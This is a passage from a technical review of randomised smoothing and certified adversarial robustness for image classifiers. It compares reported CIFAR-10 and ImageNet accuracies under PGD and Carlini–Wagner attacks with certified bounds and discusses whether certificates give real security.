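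Li and colleagues measured accuracies well above their guarantees. They suggested that their bound might be too loose, or that future attacks might do more damage than the ones they tried. Cohen and colleagues soon showed with a tighter bound that the first one was loose, but this left open whether the attacks were strong. Li and colleagues pointed out in reply that the paper with the tighter bound included no tests against real attacks.

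### The CIFAR-10 results of 2019

Pinot and colleagues reported the comparison most favourable to noise. They added noise to the image and averaged each step of the PGD attack over 80 noise draws. The attack could change each colour value by up to 0.06 on the [−1,1] scale, or about 7.7 steps out of 255.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
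| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.32 | 87.6% | 56.6% | 51.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 82.4% | 58.7% | 48.9% |
| Laplace noise, σ = 0.32 | 89.1% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Laplace noise, σ = 0.5 | 84.6% | 58.9% | 47.9% |

In every row with noise, accuracy under attack is higher than with adversarial training. Pinot and colleagues warn that averaging over far more than 80 draws would make these results less favourable, though accuracy could not fall below their guarantee.

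That guarantee is almost worthless for the PGD column. A change of 0.06 in each of 3,072 values has a 2-norm of 3.3, which is 6.7 times the noise's standard deviation when σ = 0.5. At that size, even the tight bound on adversarial risk guarantees an accuracy of only about 5 in a billion. The bound would guarantee 58.7% only if the attacker could change each colour value by at most about 0.8 of a step, instead of 7.7. The theorem therefore neither supports nor contradicts the measured 58.7%, and it would be equally compatible with an attack that reduced accuracy to 5%.

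The Carlini–Wagner column can't be compared with a guarantee either, because the paper gives no size limit for this attack. Without one, the attacker could eventually turn any picture into a picture of something else. The adversarially trained network still answered correctly on 46.8% of images, so either the attack had an unstated limit or the search stopped too early.

On ImageNet, noise did much worse than adversarial training against PGD. Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 6.1% for a noise network with σ = 0.1, and from 73.9% to 23.9% for a network from an earlier project on large-scale adversarial training. Noise did better against the other two attacks, with 30.1% accuracy compared with 10.0% under Carlini–Wagner, and 25.5% compared with 9.7% under elastic-net. One would expect this pattern from the dimension limits on infinity-norm protection.

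### Signs of a weak attack

Several details suggest that the 2019 attacks were too weak to give a reliable upper limit.

The undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 38.4% accuracy under the PGD attack, only 7 percentage points less than the network adversarially trained against this kind of attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 3.4%.

The PGD attack also hadn't converged. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.32, accuracy was 72.0% after 10 steps, 64.1% after 15 and 56.6% after 20, so it was still falling by 1.5 percentage points per step. Each step moves a colour value by 0.006. Twenty steps are just enough to take a value from one end of its allowed range to the other if every step goes in the right direction, but many don't because the gradients are noisy.

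The Carlini–Wagner attack became less effective when it ran for longer. On CIFAR-100 with σ = 0.32, accuracy under attack rose from 32.8% after 20 steps to 36.4% after 50 and 40.0% after 60. A plausible explanation is that a longer search finds a smaller perturbation, which moves the image only just past the decision boundary, so fresh noise often carries it back. This would also explain why a tiny amount of noise seemed to help so much on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.01, a little over one step out of 255, accuracy under the 60-step attack was 29.4%, compared with 3.4% without noise. An attacker who expected noise would push the image further past the boundary.

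The infinity-norm results also conflict with those for PixelDP. Lecuyer and colleagues found that PixelDP was 8 points behind the Madry network at size 0.01 on the [0,1] scale, and the gap grew with larger attacks. Pinot and colleagues tested at the equivalent of 0.03 and found noise ahead by 11 to 13 points. Lecuyer and colleagues restarted their search 15 times for each image, which gives an attack more chances to succeed. This may explain some of the conflict, but the networks also weren't identical.

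### One answer or a vote

The experiments also measured different classifiers. Pinot and colleagues tested single outputs of the randomised network, while PixelDP and the certificates from Cohen and colleagues apply to smoothed classifiers. The same network's accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether each prediction is a single output or a vote over many.

Suppose a two-label network has a flat boundary and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. An attacker pushes the image straight towards the boundary:

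| Size of attack | Chance that one answer is correct | Answer by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | correct |
| 0.5σ | 78% | correct |
| 1.0σ | 61% | correct |
| 1.5σ | 41% | wrong |
| 2.0σ | 24% | wrong |

If every test image were like this one, an attack of size σ would leave the voting classifier at 100% accuracy and the single-answer network at 61%. At 1.5σ, the voting classifier would fall to 0% and the single-answer network to 41%. A smoothed classifier's certified accuracy can therefore exceed the single-draw accuracy under attack.

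The best attack also depends on whether the network takes a vote or answers once. To defeat a vote, the attacker only needs to bring the correct label slightly below the top rival. If the network answers once, going past that point keeps raising the chance of a mistake. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so it suits voting networks much better than those that answer once. Many of the noisy networks' accuracies under this attack were close to 50%, as one would expect if it often stopped near a tie. But the adversarially trained network also scored 46.8% without noise, so stopping near a tie can't be the only explanation.

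### Certified accuracy in recent work

Certified accuracy has improved a lot since PixelDP. The next table gives Sun and colleagues' 2-norm results on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noise draws per certificate. The first three rows use an existing diffusion model to clean the noisy image before classification. The last row is their two-stage system, which chooses the noise for each image and uses a classifier fine-tuned for that system.

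| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

At a radius of 0.5, Zhong and Tandon's method and the diffusion denoiser with extra training data in their comparison both achieved higher figures than these.

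The corresponding ImageNet figures are:

| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the two-stage system at every radius up to 1.5. But the system covers a wider range of radii than any one fixed σ.

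Certified accuracy falls to zero because 10,000 draws can certify a radius of at most 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. The zeros don't measure the effect of attacks. Accuracy under a real attack would normally fall more gradually.

The 64.4% accuracy certified at a radius of 0.5 holds against every attack up to that size in this norm. It is higher than the just over 60% that PixelDP's ImageNet network retained in 2018 when tested with one attack method at that size. The newer classifier is much larger and more accurate, so better proofs aren't the only reason for the improvement.

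The infinity-norm guarantees remain far weaker. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who can change each value by 8 steps out of 255 can make a perturbation with a 2-norm of up to 1.74. The best certified accuracy in the table at radius 1.75 is 8.8%, so these certificates guarantee the same accuracy against this attacker. Pinot and colleagues report 45.6% accuracy for the adversarially trained network under a PGD attack of almost this size. Because these are different networks, neither one's true accuracy under attack has to lie between the two numbers, but the gap shows how much weaker a 2-norm certificate becomes when converted to an infinity-norm guarantee.

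### Two norms in one chart

In 2026, Dhar and colleagues tried to narrow the difference between certified and measured robustness. They plot certified accuracy by 2-norm radius alongside measured accuracy under infinity-norm attacks. In their view, conservative certificates explain the difference for small perturbations, and the mismatch between norms widens it for large ones. Both effects are real, but the vertical distance between the two accuracies on such a chart measures neither. Measured accuracy at an infinity-norm radius of 8 steps on CIFAR-10 should be compared with certified accuracy at a 2-norm radius of 1.74, near the far end of the chart's range.

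They report certified accuracies of 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.6% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. These depend on the doubtful claim that a stack of their blocks is no more sensitive than one block. Their figures for other methods also look wrong. For plain smoothing on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, they list 67.1% at radius 0, 48.7% at 0.25 and zero at 0.5. Cohen and colleagues reported nearly the same nonzero percentages at radii of 0 and 0.5, so the 48.7% seems to be in the wrong column. Another entry gives Adaptive Randomized Smoothing a certified accuracy of 16.2% at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 6σ, and certifying it for even one image would take about 7 billion noise samples at the usual confidence.

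They measured accuracy under attack using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. On chest X-rays, an infinity-norm attack of 8 steps lowered their network's accuracy from 89.5% to 88.6% with APGD and to 86.9% with AutoAttack. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from 89.1% to about 74% under both.

A loss of less than 1 percentage point under APGD could mean that the network is unusually robust, or that its randomness interfered with the attack. Dhar and colleagues note that attackers have often defeated uncertified randomised defences by averaging over the internal noise. Their network draws new random filters and new attention noise on each run, so a convincing test has to average over both. The certificate can't show which explanation is right, because it applies to much smaller perturbations and its proof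 is in doubt.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates don't yet provide security and may create a false sense of it. Their main objection is that an image can carry a certificate even if someone has already attacked it. They accept that attacked images may tend to have smaller certified radii, because such images lie near a decision boundary, but call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable and useful signal at present.

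A certificate is also informative when the image has already been attacked. If an attack of length 0.3 changes a classifier's answer, the original image lies 0.3 from the attacked one and gets a different answer, so a valid certificate for the attacked image can't have a radius above 0.3. In general, the certified radius of a successfully attacked image can't exceed the size of the perturbation that produced it. If a deployer can assume that no attack exceeds size r, and accepts only answers certified beyond r, every accepted answer is the one the classifier would have given to the original image, though that answer may itself be wrong.

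Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the label stays constant when the attacker is bound by a known limit. Deployers rarely know such a limit. If the system rejects answers with small certificates, an attacker can also get a correct answer rejected by shrinking its certificate without changing the label. An attack of size r can reduce the radius certified by Cohen and colleagues' method by at most r, so an image needs an original radius of at least 2r to be sure of passing the test after the attack. In the ImageNet results with σ = 0.5, 64.4% of images are guaranteed not to get a wrong answer under attacks of size 0.5, but only the 52.4% with a radius of at least 1.0 are certain to get a correct answer that the system also accepts.

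Lecuyer and colleagues had already tested this kind of filter on CIFAR-10. When they kept only predictions with a certified radius above 0.05, more than 60% of predictions remained, and 93.9% of those were correct. Under attacks with a 2-norm of up to 1.1, the remaining predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the Madry network's. The proof covers only attacks up to 0.05, so the benefit against larger attacks was observed but is not guaranteed. It suggests that a prediction's certified radius also helps in judging how well it will withstand attacks beyond that radius.

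Another objection is that certificates help attackers. An attacker who knows the radius can skip the region where no adversarial example can exist and search further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. The guarantee still holds if the certificate is public, because the proof doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker with a copy of the network could also compute the radius themselves, so secrecy mainly hinders attackers who can only submit images and read the answers.

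They also write that an attacker can negate a certificate by working in a different norm. Their own theorem is more precise. A certificate of radius r in the p-norm rules out attacks in the q-norm up to

r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)),

where d is the number of values in the image. If q is smaller than p, the factor is 1 and nothing is lost, so a 2-norm certificate of 0.5 also covers every 1-norm attack up to 0.5. The loss occurs when q is larger. Against infinity-norm attacks on an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same certificate covers only a third of a step out of 255.

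Users may also find a radius hard to interpret. Cullen and colleagues point out that a 2-norm radius of 2 around an image might contain many other genuine images in one dataset and none in another. They suggest mapping where real inputs lie, so that users can judge what a radius means for their own data. They also want researchers to report computing time, memory and how well the work can run in parallel, because certification methods differ in all of these. The main competition for verifying neural networks makes such comparisons, but only among methods that trace bounds through the layers, which excludes randomised smoothing.

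Cullen and colleagues discuss two objections to their position. The first is that partial protection is still an improvement. They agree, but answer that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other defences, a result they call "security theater". They compare this to differential privacy, where companies can advertise a formal guarantee while disclosing little about how they apply it. The second objection is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand the limits. They answer that non-specialists will come to rely on the results as the methods spread.

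The two answers differ on what users will believe, not on the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues call for studies of how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. Some of the risk would disappear if every certificate came with its norm, radius, pixel scale and confidence level, and a plain warning that the label may be wrong.
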